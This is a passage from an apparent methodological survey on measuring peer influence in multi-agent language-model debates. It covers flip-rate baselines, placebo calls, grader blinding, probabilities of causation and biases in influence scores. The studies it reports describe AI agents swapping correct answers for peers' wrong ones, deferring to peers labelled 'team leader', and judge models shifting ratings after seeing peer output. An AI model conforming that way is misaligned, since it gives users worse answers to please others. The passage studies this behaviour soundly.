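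### The message and the speaker

The 66.5% is a response to the message's content. Hu and Qu did not sample, so it can't be sampling noise, and asking for a second answer produced only 10.3% by itself. Whether it counts as peer influence depends on the definition.

If peer influence means any change that occurs because an agent read its peers' answers, it includes the agent's response to the content of those answers, since in a debate that content comes from a peer. The no-speaker prompt then cannot serve as the no-peer condition, because it still contains the peer's answer. Subtracting its rate would remove most of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. This definition is usually the one that matters to people building multi-agent systems, because a copied mistake does the same damage whether the agent deferred to its peer or treated the text as evidence.

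The claim that agents defer to other speakers is narrower, and testing it requires the no-speaker prompt as the baseline. Against that baseline, the labelled people in Hu and Qu's experiment had a negative effect on average and the expert panel had a positive one. Hu and Qu prefer to define the social effect this way, and recommend that studies report the re-ask rate, the no-speaker rate and the rate with a labelled speaker separately.

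Even if an agent's answer depends on who is speaking, the cause may not be social pressure. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people take others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which they go along to be accepted. An expert panel could have either kind of influence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) varies the two separately. In one task, a group chooses which fruit to display in a room. In some prompts, the peers have seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting, and in others they have not. The peers may also be regular teammates or strangers whom the agent will not work with again. If the agent's answer depends on whether it will work with the peers again, information about the room is an unlikely explanation.

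The no-speaker prompt may not remove the speaker. The lines arrive together with a request, so a model might take them as a claim by the person asking. Hu and Qu think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the rate stayed between 67.7% and 80.4% when they presented the same answer as part of a retrieved reference, an unknown webpage or a corrupted log. The size of the effect may not carry over to much larger models, which they did not test, though within the Qwen2.5 family the larger models changed more of their answers.

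### Hiding the peers from the grader

The experimenter can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters, but an open-ended answer needs a grader, often another language model. If the grader reads the whole exchange, a lower score in the peer condition may mean that the agent's answer got worse, or that the peers' messages led the grader to score the same answer lower.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* separates these two effects. Agents wrote answers of one to three sentences, read statements from six peers and answered again. Judge models then rated the truthfulness of each final answer from 1 to 5, once seeing only the question and the answer (blind) and once also seeing the peers' statements (informed). The answer is the same both times, so a systematic difference between the ratings must come from showing the judge the peers' statements.

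On TruthfulQA, the Mistral-7B judge tended to rate answers higher after seeing that all the peers were correct, and lower after seeing that they were all wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a higher rating changed by a factor of about 1.9 in each case. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini shifted the other way by smaller amounts, and Qwen2.5 barely shifted. A Mistral judge that sees whether the peers were correct would therefore exaggerate the damage done by wrong peers, while a Gemma judge would understate it.

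A grader that doesn't see the peers' output can still grade poorly. When the judges rated answers already known to be right or wrong, the right ones averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When they could also see the benchmark's correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The grader should therefore see the correct answer when one exists, but it should never see the peers' output.

Blind ratings also allow comparisons between features of the peer prompt. In the same experiment, attributing text to named people lowered the average rating of the agents' answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points, while repeating the text six times without names changed it by about 0.02 at most. By this measure, the speaker matters more relative to repetition than Hu and Qu's results would suggest. But the attributed version also used first-person phrasing and seemed to come from six separate people, so the names alone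 may not explain the difference.

Giving one peer a title, such as "team leader", had a clearer effect. When all six peers were wrong, agents endorsed the false answer on TruthfulQA 39.7% of the time if one peer had a title and 25.5% of the time if none did. The overall rate of 32.6% for wrong peers is the average of these two figures. The rate without peers was 14.2%, so wrong peers raised it more than twice as much when one of them had a title.

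Grading errors can also distort a study of flips, because the grader has to decide whether a differently worded answer has changed in substance. Hu and Qu hid the answer options from two of their models and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each free-text answer matched the correct one. The no-speaker prompt then produced harmful revisions in 75.4% of cases, only 26.5 points more than the plain re-ask. This implies a re-ask rate of about 49%, compared with 7.5% when the same two models chose from listed options. Free-text answers may be that unstable, or some of the apparent changes may be grading errors. The same blind grader should score both conditions, so that its errors affect both rates and are less likely to be mistaken for peer influence.

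## Estimating influence from counts of changed answers

In an experiment with a matched no-peer condition, the simplest estimate of peer influence is the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate in the peer condition minus the rate in the no-peer condition. The main experiment by Hao and colleagues provides the counts needed to calculate this estimate and enough detail to show what it leaves out.

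The researchers' five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 MMLU-Pro questions. Eight of these had no second-round records, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, the researchers made three separate second-round calls from the same first answer: one without peers, one with the four peers' answers, and one with their answers and reasoning.

| Second round | Flips | Flip rate | Excess flip rate |
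|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,923 | 36.98% | |
| With peers' answers | 2,436 | 46.85% | 9.87 points |
| With peers' answers and reasoning | about 2,629 | 50.56% | 13.58 points |

The last column is arithmetic on the published rates. The flip rate after reading peers' answers is almost five times the excess.

The subtraction works even with a single call per pair in each condition. Suppose a given pair flips with probability *r* alone and *s* with peers. One call is far too little to estimate *r* or *s* for that pair, but the errors average out across thousands of pairs, and the flip rate with peers minus the flip rate alone is an unbiased estimate of the average of *s* − *r*.

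The same subtraction applies to accuracy. The agents' first answers were right 36.88% of the time, and their answers after reading their peers' were right 44.48% of the time, a gain of 7.6 points. But accuracy also rose to 42.17% when the agents reconsidered alone, so 2.3 of those points came from the peers. The count of harmful changes needs the same correction. After reading their peers' answers, 501 agents swapped a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, but 452 agents abandoned a correct answer when they reconsidered alone, so the count of 501 overstates the harm the peers caused.

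*Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial and physical reasoning in models that read both images and text, uses this subtraction to compare models. When asked for a final answer with no peer shown, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned a correct answer on 12.79% of items and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 10.00%, while Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 almost never did. If peers had the same effect on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, comparing raw flip rates would still make GPT-5.6 Sol look nearly 13 percentage points more compliant.

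### The same pairs with and without peers

Because every pair went through both conditions, we can also cross-tabulate the results. Hao and colleagues report that 1,342 of the 2,436 pairs that flipped after seeing peers' answers also flipped alone. We can get the other cells of the table by subtraction.

| | Flips with peers' answers | Keeps its answer with peers' answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
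| Flips alone | 1,342 | 581 | 1,923 |
| Keeps its answer alone | 1,094 | 2,183 | 3,277 |
| Total | 2,436 | 2,764 | 5,200 |

Only pairs in which the two conditions gave different outcomes contribute to the excess. Of the 5,200 pairs, 1,094 had a changed answer only with peers, and 581 had one only when the agent was alone. The excess with peers is therefore 513 pairs, or 9.87% of the total.

It is tempting to read the table as a list of causes, with 1,342 agents that would have flipped anyway, 1,094 that their peers moved and 581 that their peers held in place. That would be correct if the solo call revealed what the agent would have done in the peer call had the peers been absent. But the solo call is a separate draw. (The researchers set the temperature to zero, but as the disagreements among the five copies show, GPT-4o's answers still varied.)

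A pair that flips with probability 0.5 in any second round, whatever its peers write, has a one-in-four chance of landing in each of the four inner cells. Such pairs add equally, on average, to the 1,094 and the 581. If peers had no effect on any pair, the two counts would be about the same. They are far apart, so the peers had an effect on average, but neither count is the number of agents that peers influenced.

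### Why one stable solo answer is weak evidence

Hao and colleagues try to isolate that number with a stricter definition. A pair shows strict conformity if the agent keeps its answer in the solo call but adopts a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers. In 1,094 pairs, the agent changed its answer only with peers. It adopted a peer's answer in 960 of these pairs and gave some other answer in 134. The researchers divide the 960 by the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer in the solo call, which gives a strict-conformity rate of 29.3% (95% confidence interval 27.5% to 31.2%).

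The 29.3% figure is larger than the 9.87-point excess partly because it has a smaller denominator. As a share of all 5,200 pairs, strict conformity is still 18.5%, almost twice the excess.

Chance can produce strict conformity because unsteady agents sometimes pass the solo check. The pair that flips half the time regardless of its peers will keep its answer in the solo call half the time, and will then still have a 50% chance of flipping in the peer call. If its flips land on peers' answers, a large group of such pairs will have a strict-conformity rate of 50% without any peer influence.

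Counting only flips that match a peer's answer excludes few of the flips that happen by chance. Of the 2,436 flips with peers, only 295 (about 12%) went to an answer that no peer had given. The peers are copies of the same model, so an agent that changes its answer by chance will often switch to one that a peer already gave.

Reversing the solo check gives a rough idea of how much sampling noise it fails to exclude. In the original direction, 1,094 of the 3,277 pairs that kept their answer alone flipped with peers, or 33.4%, counting flips to any answer. In the reverse direction, 581 of the 2,764 pairs that kept their answer with peers flipped alone, or 21.0%, even though no peers were present to persuade them. The 21.0% is only a rough guide to the noise because the reversed check selects a different set of pairs and because peers may have influenced some of the 581 to keep their answers.

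Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a model that keeps its answer in one test may still often change it in another. Hao and colleagues picked out 145 cases in which GPT-4o had twice kept a correct answer that the prompt presented as its own, once when reconsidering alone and once after seeing a peer's wrong answer. When the researchers made new calls on the same cases and showed GPT-4o a peer's wrong answer without an argument for it, GPT-4o adopted that answer 45.5% of the time. The new calls used different prompts and peer materials, which may account for much of the change.

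Adding solo calls makes the check stricter, but only gradually. An agent whose answers vary between calls and that passes by luck is still as likely to change its answer by chance in the peer condition.

Strict conformity also misses some peer influence. It excludes all 1,923 pairs that flipped in the solo call, yet 1,181 of these adopted a peer's answer when they saw one, and some probably would not have chosen that answer without the peers. Because the measure includes chance flips and omits some real influence, 29.3% is not a safe upper or lower bound on the share of agents influenced by their peers.

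### A placebo made from a second solo call

A better check is to make two no-peer calls from the same first answer. The experimenter uses the first call as the solo check and scores the second as if it were the peer condition. A pair counts if the agent keeps its answer in the first call but switches in the second to an answer that one of its peers gave, even though it never saw the peers' answers. The resulting placebo rate is the rate of strict conformity that the definition produces when peers have no influence, and the experimenter can subtract it from the rate measured in the peer condition.

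The probabilities *r* and *s* show what remains after the subtraction. For simplicity, count flips to any answer and suppose that the calls for a given pair are independent. With $E$ for an average over pairs, the rates are

$$\text{real} = \frac{E[(1-r)\,s]}{E[1-r]} \qquad \text{placebo} = \frac{E[(1-r)\,r]}{E[1-r]}$$

and their difference is

$$\frac{E[(1-r)(s-r)]}{E[1-r]}$$

This is an average of the peer effect *s* − *r* that gives more weight to pairs that are steady without peers. If peers affect no agent, it is zero no matter how unsteady the agents are.

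Hao and colleagues made only one solo call per pair in the main experiment, so their counts do not determine the placebo rate. If all pairs had the same 37.0% chance of flipping alone, the placebo rate would also be 37.0%, higher than the 33.4% they observed with peers. If every pair either always or never flipped alone, the placebo rate would be zero. The two-by-two table rules out equal chances, because pairs that flipped alone also flipped with peers 69.8% of the time, more than twice the rate of the other pairs. The placebo rate could still fall within a wide range between zero and 37.0%.

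A separate set of 500 cases comes closer to a placebo comparison. The researchers constructed one wrong answer for each question. GPT-4o chose that answer 63.6% of the time when a peer gave it, and 8.2% of the time when it reconsidered alone without having seen it. The 8.2% must be coincidence, so the excess is 55.4 points. This is far larger than in the main experiment, largely because the researchers had selected questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead.

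An experimenter can also skip the solo check and compare how often the agent gives the peers' answer with and without the peers present. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) does this by asking each question many times in both conditions. Sampling noise alone can make the two rates differ in either direction, so the researchers test the difference against sampling variation before treating it as conformity.

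### Flips that peers prevent

A more serious objection to the excess flip rate is that it measures only the net effect of peers. In the main experiment, up to three of an agent's four peers could agree with it, and their support may stop it from abandoning an answer that it would have abandoned alone. The subtraction offsets these prevented flips against the flips that peers cause. An excess of 513 pairs is therefore equally consistent with 513 caused flips and no prevented ones, and with 1,000 caused and 487 prevented.

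Kumaran and colleagues found strong effects in both directions with their latitude questions. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, it changed that answer 12% of the time after neutral advice, almost never after advice that agreed, and 85.0% of the time after advice that disagreed. If nine in ten messages had agreed and the rest had disagreed, the overall rate of change would have been about 8.5%, slightly below the rate with neutral advice. An experimenter using only that overall rate would report a small steadying effect, even though the disagreeing messages had reversed most of the choices they contradicted.

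Peers can prevent an agent from changing its answer only if it would sometimes do so without them. Gemma never changed a visible answer after neutral advice, so agreeing advice could not reduce the number of changes in that condition. GPT-4o changed its answer 37% of the time without peers, so there were many changes that peers could prevent.

Prevention probably matters more as a debate goes on. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round runs, 70% of the Llama-3.1-8B groups made no answer changes after the first exchange when they debated, compared with 14% when the agents reflected alone. The gap was smaller for Gemma-4-E4B (88% against 67%) and Qwen3.5-9B (90% against 80%). Agents that have converged on an answer keep reading messages that support it. Subtracting solo changes from debate changes in the later rounds alone would therefore suggest that peers reduce changes, although the peers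 helped produce the agreement.

Qwen3-Plus is an extreme case. Its excess is about −26 points, even though 169 of its pairs met the definition of strict conformity.

Splitting the pairs by how many peers agreed with the agent, then subtracting within each group, would separate some of these effects. Hao and colleagues report part of the data this requires. Among agents that started with a correct answer and kept it when alone, the share that adopted a peer's wrong answer fell steeply as more peers agreed with the agent.

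| Peers who shared the agent's correct answer | Agents | Adopted a peer's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 98 | 68.4% |
| 1 of 4 | 238 | 41.6% |
| 2 of 4 | 362 | 22.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 768 | 6.3% |

Sampling noise could also produce this pattern. An answer that three other copies also gave is probably the model's most common answer, so the agent would rarely change it even without seeing theirs. If no other copy gave the agent's answer, it was probably an unusual sample, and the agent may well change it without any peer influence. To tell how much of the decline comes from the peers, the experimenter would need the flip rate without peers at each level of support.

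Another option is to make every peer disagree. In one part of *Geometric Parrots*, three constructed peers always contradict the model's first answer, so the model never keeps its answer because a peer agreed with it. The result is easier to interpret but less informative about ordinary debates, in which some peers agree.

### What share of the flips needed the peers?

Estimating peer influence means asking how many of the 2,436 flips that happened after agents read their peers' answers would not have happened otherwise. Epidemiologists and courts ask the same question when a person falls ill after exposure to a chemical. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred. Here the exposure is the peers' answers and the outcome is a flip.

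Write $F_1$ for the flip rate with peers and $F_0$ for the flip rate alone. If nothing confounds the comparison, Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity, *PN*, lies between two limits:

$$\frac{\max(0,\; F_1 - F_0)}{F_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(F_1,\; 1 - F_0)}{F_1}$$

For the main experiment, the lower limit is (46.85 − 36.98) / 46.85, or 21%. If 36.98% of pairs would have flipped alone, then at most 36.98% of pairs both flipped with peers and would have flipped anyway. Since 46.85% flipped with peers, at least 9.87% of pairs flipped with peers but would not have flipped alone. With the peers' reasoning included, the same calculation gives 27%.

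This lower limit requires the pairs in the two conditions to be comparable, so that the difference in flip rates comes from the peers and not from the selection of pairs. Running every pair in both conditions ensures this, provided that the prompts differ only in the peers' text. The limit also treats the two flip rates as exact, although in practice both have sampling error. It requires no assumption about prevented flips.

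The 21% is the exact share of flips that needed the peers only if peers never prevent a flip. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Tian and Pearl complain that people often report the ratio as the fraction of cases attributable to an exposure without stating this condition. The condition looks doubtful for language-model agents, because agreeing advice made Gemma much less likely to change its answer. If peers did prevent some flips, the true share is higher than 21%.

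Courts have sometimes held an exposure responsible for a harm if it more than doubled the risk, since the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure (the probability of necessity) must then exceed one half. Reading peers' answers multiplied GPT-4o's flip rate by only 1.27, so the published rates do not establish that a randomly chosen flip from the peer condition more likely than not depended on reading those answers.

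The two flip rates do not establish the opposite either, because the upper limit on the share of flips with peers that would not have happened alone is 100%. About 63% of pairs would have kept their answer alone, which is more than the 46.85% that flipped with peers. Every flip with peers could therefore have come from a pair that would have kept its answer alone, provided that every pair that would have flipped alone kept its answer with peers. That is hard to believe, but it is consistent with the two rates. The upper limit falls below 100% only when the rates add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to about 84%.

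The two-by-two table does not give a better limit. Of the 2,436 pairs, 1,342 (55%) also flipped alone, but a solo flip shows only that the agent sometimes flips without peers. It might not have flipped without them on the particular occasion when it read them, so 55% is not a lower limit on the share of flips that would have happened anyway.

Strict conformity concerns a related quantity, which Tian and Pearl call the probability of sufficiency. Here, it is the probability that an agent that kept its answer when working alone would have flipped if it had read its peers' responses. Their formulas give a range of 513/3,277 to 2,436/3,277, or 15.7% to 74.3%. The strict-conformity rate of 29.3% is only one of many values in this range.

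*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter limits from covariates, which are measured characteristics of the cases. Suppose that half of an experiment's pairs have peers who mostly disagree with the agent, and that reading them raises the flip rate from 20% to 60%. The other half have peers who mostly agree, and reading them lowers the flip rate from 54% to 34%. Overall, the rate rises from 37% to 47%, close to the GPT-4o figures, and the lower limit is again 21%. When the halves are analyzed separately, at least 40 of every 60 flips in the first half would not have happened without the peers. Those flips alone are 43% of all flips in the peer condition, so the lower limit doubles.

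Each group must have enough pairs, or each pair enough reruns, to estimate the group's flip rates well. If every pair is its own group with only one call per condition, each of the 1,094 pairs that flipped only with peers counts as a flip that needed peers, and the lower limit appears to be 45%. This repeats the mistake of treating one unchanged solo answer as proof that the agent is stable.

### Attributing a single flip

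With enough reruns of one pair, an experimenter can put limits on the probability that the message caused a single flip. The agent from the first section gives answer B in 30 of 100 second rounds without a peer's message and in 90 of 100 with it. If it answers B after reading the message, the formulas give a probability between 67% and 78% that it would not have done so without the message. The upper limit is below 100% because the two rates add up to more than 100%.

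Switches can be attributed to the peer's message with much more confidence when the agent rarely changes its answer alone. If 30 solo reruns all return the agent's first answer, its chance of changing alone is probably below 9.5%. If the agent then switches in 90% of runs with the peer's message, at least 89% of those switches would not have happened without the message. The experimenter can be fairly confident that any one of them depended on the message, but only after dozens of runs.

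*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), which also deals with single cases, multiplies the probability of causation by the probability of exposure when it is uncertain whether a person was exposed. Experiments don't need this correction because the peer's message is in the prompt. The correction could matter for logs from a working multi-agent system, where an earlier message may have dropped out of the agent's context before the agent answered.

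Another difficulty is that a sampled model fits Tian and Pearl's assumptions awkwardly at best. They treat probabilities as ignorance about fixed conditions, such as a patient's genes, which would be the same with or without the exposure, and they warn that this approach fails for systems with intrinsic randomness. A new call to a model normally makes new random draws, so there may be no fact about what the agent would have answered on that occasion without the message, only probabilities of its possible answers. In that case, we can claim at most that the message raised the above agent's chance of answering B from 30% to 90%.

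### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Evidence from inside a single call might help where counts of final answers are not enough. The most direct attempt so far is the early read-out by Batra and colleagues, which makes an agent answer right after reading the round's message. For every changed answer in the first three rounds after the initial answers, except on numerical questions, they recorded the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability at that point.

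The table shows how often that letter already matched the changed answer. The paired difference is between debate and reflection on questions that had changed answers in both conditions.

| Model | Debate | Reflection | Paired difference | Questions with a higher rate in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points | 64% |
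| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points | 86% |

Because the comparison is paired by question, the gap is unlikely to have arisen only because different questions produced changes in the two conditions. When agents kept their previous answer, the forced early answer matched it 97% to 99% of the time in both debate and reflection, so forcing an early answer does not simply fail to register the agent's eventual choice.

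On Qwen3.5-9B, the gap between debate and reflection persisted with neutral filler but nearly vanished when the model reasoned about another question before the forced answer. The gap shrank mostly because the reflection rate more than doubled, to 48.0%, while the debate rate fell by about 13 points, to 52.6%. Perhaps the unrelated reasoning made the model more likely to switch from its earlier answer to an alternative that was already fairly likely. Either way, the control does not show that unrelated reasoning eliminates the peers' influence.

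These rates also give a lower limit on the share of changes that peers caused, if we assume that changes that would have happened anyway are in place early as often in debate as in reflection. For Qwen, that is 22.3% of the time. Qwen's overall rate in debate is 65.4%, so peers must have caused at least 55% of the changes there, even if all the changes they caused were in place early. The same calculation gives lower limits of 41% for Gemma and 26% for Llama.

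The assumption may well be wrong. A peer's message could speed up a change that the agent would have reached anyway through its own reasoning. This would raise the early match rate in debate even though the peer caused no additional flips. A late change doesn't prove independence either, because an agent may need to work through a peer's argument before accepting it. The read-out shows when in a call the answer changed, but finding out whether the agent would have changed it alone still requires solo reruns of the same question.

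## Comparing answer distributions over repeated runs

A flip count uses one answer from each condition, so it can't distinguish an agent that wavers slightly from one whose view has completely changed. With many runs per question, an experimenter can instead estimate how often the agent gives each answer with and without the peer's message, and compare the two distributions.

Comparing answer distributions can detect effects that would be missed by checking only whether the agent's usual answer changed. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Its usual answer is still "yes", but its probability of answering otherwise has tripled.

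Comparing answer probabilities also handles cases in which the agent's first answer was a fluke that it would probably abandon anyway. Huang and Zhang found that when a model switches away from such a rarely given answer, it is mostly returning to its own distribution and deferring little to the user. If each answer is as frequent after the message as in the solo runs, the comparison correctly shows no effect.

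### From ten answers to an influence score

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to measure how much one agent influences another's answers. Each agent labels a text 0 or 1 (for example, literal or sarcastic) and gives a short explanation. It does this *M* = 10 times without seeing the other agent's output. If an agent chooses label 1 in three of its ten runs, its solo probability of label 1 is 0.3.

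The researchers then match answers with opposed labels. If the agent always chose 0 and the peer always chose 1, the researchers can only test whether the peer moves the agent from 0 towards 1. They call this match case 0:1, with the agent's label first, and use B for an agent or peer that gave both labels. The other cases are 1:0, 0:B, 1:B, B:0, B:1 and B:B. Only B:B allows tests in both directions.

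Some labels come up too rarely to make ten pairs. If an agent chose label 1 only twice, the researchers reuse those two answers until they have ten, which they call upsampling. Every direction they test therefore has ten second-round runs, however uneven the first-round answers were.

In the second round, the agent sees the text, its own earlier label and explanation, and the peer's opposing label and explanation. It reconsiders and gives a final label without an explanation. For a peer arguing for label *y*, the shift is

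$$\Delta^{y} = p^{y}_{\text{with peer}} - p^{y}_{\text{solo}}$$

If an agent chooses label 1 in three of ten solo runs and in eight of ten runs after a peer argues for it, its shift is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Positive shifts count towards an influence score and negative shifts towards a separate backfiring score. In the B:B case, the researchers add the positive shifts in both directions. The probability of label 1 can rise by at most 1 − *p*, and the probability of label 0 by at most *p*, so the total cannot exceed 1. Scores in the B:0 and B:1 cases cover only one direction and would have a lower maximum, so the researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

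They average the scores over the texts in each match case, then average the match cases with equal weight. To get the standard error of the final score, they propagate the standard error of each probability, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$. With *M* = 10 and *p* = 0.5, the standard error of one probability is 0.16, but averaging over many texts greatly reduces the error. The final 95% margins are at most 0.01.

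### Steady models that moved easily

Laustsen and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 238,682 texts: 137,454 for sarcasm, 91,964 for positive or negative sentiment, and 9,264 yes-or-no commonsense questions. They paired the four largest models with one another and with copies of themselves, and paired large models with small ones from the same family.

Most models were very consistent when they worked alone. The table shows the share of texts that received both labels over ten solo runs.

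| Model | Sarcasm | Commonsense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2% | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.1% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.1% | 35.8% | 16.3% |

Consistent labels did not always reflect evidence in the text. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same label in all ten runs to 98.2% of the sarcasm texts, although the human annotations were split about evenly. It seems to have repeated a default label when it detected few cues in the text.

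Influence scores exceeded 0.5 for most pairs. The next table gives each large model's average score when the peer was one of the other three.

| Agent receiving the message | Sarcasm | Commonsense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Gemma 3 27B was among the most consistent models when answering alone, yet it was the most easily influenced on all three tasks. Laustsen and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be influenced more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between consistency and average influence received across models and tasks (p = 0.036).

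That correlation seems to rest on twelve points, from four models on three tasks. Recalculating it from their published averages gives about 0.64. Each model appears three times, so the points are not independent and the p-value probably overstates the evidence. Qwen2.5 72B is a clear exception. It was consistent on about 95% to 98% of the texts, depending on the task, but had fairly low influence scores. The results show that consistent solo answers do not guarantee resistance to peers, but four models are too few to establish that more consistent models are generally easier to influence.

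Influence depended more on which model received the message than on which model sent it. Average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 when grouped by receiver and 0.10 when grouped by sender. Larger models were not consistently more influential. Outside same-model pairs, the smaller Gemma and Llama models influenced larger models in their own families about as much as the larger models influenced them, though small Qwen models had little effect on large ones.

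### The baseline is a first answer

The solo probability in these scores comes from fresh runs of the original prompt. The second prompt adds the peer's message, but it also shows the agent its own earlier label and explanation, asks it to reconsider, and requests a label without a new explanation. The measured shift therefore includes any effect of these other changes.

The fresh-run baseline can hide a peer's influence on texts that an agent labels inconsistently. Suppose an agent answers 0 and 1 equally often in fresh runs, but repeats its earlier answer 90% of the time when that answer is visible. When researchers show it its own 0 and a peer's 1, it answers 1 in half of the runs. The peer has raised the probability of 1 from 0.1 to 0.5. But the influence score is zero, because it compares 0.5 with the fresh-run probability, which is also 0.5.

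If the same agent ignored its peer, it would answer 1 only 10% of the time. The backfiring score would then be −0.4, even though the agent had just repeated its earlier answer.

Something like this probably explains much of the backfiring by Qwen2.5 72B. On the sarcasm texts, with Llama 3.3 70B as its peer, Qwen had an influence score of 0.13 and a backfiring score of −0.58. When the researchers removed Qwen's earlier answer from the second prompt, the scores became 0.76 and −0.03. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed in the same test, with an influence score of 0.53 both times. Laustsen and colleagues conclude that seeing its own earlier answer can protect a model from influence. That is plausible, but if so, the −0.58 is poor evidence that the peer's argument caused the backfiring.

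Explanations also affected how firmly Qwen kept its answer. When the prompt showed only the two labels, without either model's explanation, Qwen's influence score was 0.53 and its backfiring score was −0.09. In another test, the researchers swapped the two models' labels and explanations, so that each model saw the other's answer as its own. Llama 3.3 70B's influence score with gpt-oss-20b as its peer fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and gpt-oss-20b's score in the reverse pairing rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models favoured gpt-oss-20b's answers, regardless of which model the prompt credited. Explanations from gpt-oss-20b averaged 23 words, compared with 7 for Llama's, and often gave an argument where Llama's only asserted the label.

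The first-answer baseline can also exaggerate influence, because a request to reconsider might change an answer whatever the peer said. The researchers partly addressed this by testing agents with peers that agreed with them. They took sarcasm texts that the agent and the peer had both given the same label in all ten runs, and ran the second round as before. If the request alone often changed answers, it should have done so here too. For the four large models, the average shift away from the shared label was at most 0.08.

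This makes it unlikely that the request to reconsider explains Gemma's scores of around 0.8. But the peer's agreement may have made the agent less likely to change its answer, so the check does not show what the agent would do if it reconsidered alone. The check also excludes the texts on which the agent's solo answers varied, where a request to reconsider is most likely to matter.

Llama 3.1 8B did not pass the check. On sarcasm texts that it had labelled 0 in all ten solo runs, it switched to 1 in 83% of second-round runs when Llama 3.3 70B had also labelled the text 0. When the larger model had labelled the text 1, it switched in 84% of runs, though there were only 20 such texts. It almost never switched from 1 to 0 when the peer's response supported 0. Something about the second prompt seems to have pushed it towards label 1 regardless of the peer's response. The 84% still counts as an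 influence score of 0.84.

Subtracting the answer probabilities from a matched no-peer re-ask, instead of those from the first round, would address these problems.

### Influence scores from noise alone

Even with a matched baseline, counting positive and negative shifts separately creates a bias. Suppose an agent chooses each label with probability 0.5, whether or not it reads a peer's message. Ten runs in each condition will rarely give exactly five of each label. The difference between the two estimated probabilities has a standard deviation of

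$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{M}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{10}} \approx 0.22$$

The shift is positive on about 41% of such texts, negative on another 41% and zero on the rest. The signed shifts average zero, as expected. But if the influence score counts every negative shift as zero, it averages about 0.09. The backfiring score is about −0.09 for the same reason. An agent that ignores its peer would therefore seem to be persuaded on some texts and provoked on others.

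In the B:B case, the influence score adds the positive shifts from two directions, which doubles the bias to about 0.18. Testing more texts narrows the margins of error but leaves the score too high, so small margins do not show that the score is accurate. More runs per text would reduce the bias, but slowly, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*M*.

An agent whose answers hardly vary produces little noise that could be miscounted as peer influence. If it chooses label 0 almost every time in both conditions, both estimated probabilities of label 1 will be close to zero. The overall scores still contain some noise because all match cases are weighted equally, which gives rare cases a lot of influence. With Gemma 3 27B as the agent and Qwen2.5 72B as the peer, the commonsense results included 46 instances in the B:B case and 1,001 in the 1:0 case, but each case made up one seventh of the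 final score.

But Gemma's high scores do not depend on the texts where its solo answers varied. In every match case where its ten solo answers were identical, its influence score was between 0.51 and 0.98 with each of the three other large models as its peer. Sampling noise could not plausibly produce shifts that large.

The bias matters more for gpt-oss-20b, which gave both labels to 58% of the sarcasm texts. In the B:B case with Llama 3.3 70B as its peer, its influence score was 0.14. An agent that ignored its peer would score about 0.18 on texts it split evenly and about 0.10 on texts it split nine to one, so 0.14 is no evidence that Llama persuaded it. Its backfiring score in the same case was −0.44, which is too large to be noise but might only reflect the agent's tendency to repeat the answer it was shown. When its peer was a copy of itself, its influence score was 0.67, well above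 what noise could explain.

The model's resistance to other models on this task seems real, because its scores were also low (0.04 to 0.19) on sarcasm texts it had labelled the same way in all ten solo runs.

Keeping the sign of every shift avoids this bias. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* does this with 100 runs per condition. Models choose a word to fill a blank in a sentence, with or without a list of other participants' answers. Neither prompt shows the model an earlier answer of its own, so the difference between the two conditions reflects the list. When ten participants all chose a word that the model sometimes wrote on its own, its probability of choosing that word rose by 49 percentage points on average. The probability of choosing the participants' word did not change when that word was far in meaning from the model's usual answer.

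This design has a small upward bias because the participants always back whichever word of a pair the model chose less often alone, and the same solo runs provide the baseline. If a model splits evenly between two words, the less frequent one will come up about 46 times in 100 by chance and return to about 50 in the next set of runs. That adds at most about four points, far less than 49. Using a separate set of solo runs to choose the word would remove the bias.

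### A permutation test for one question

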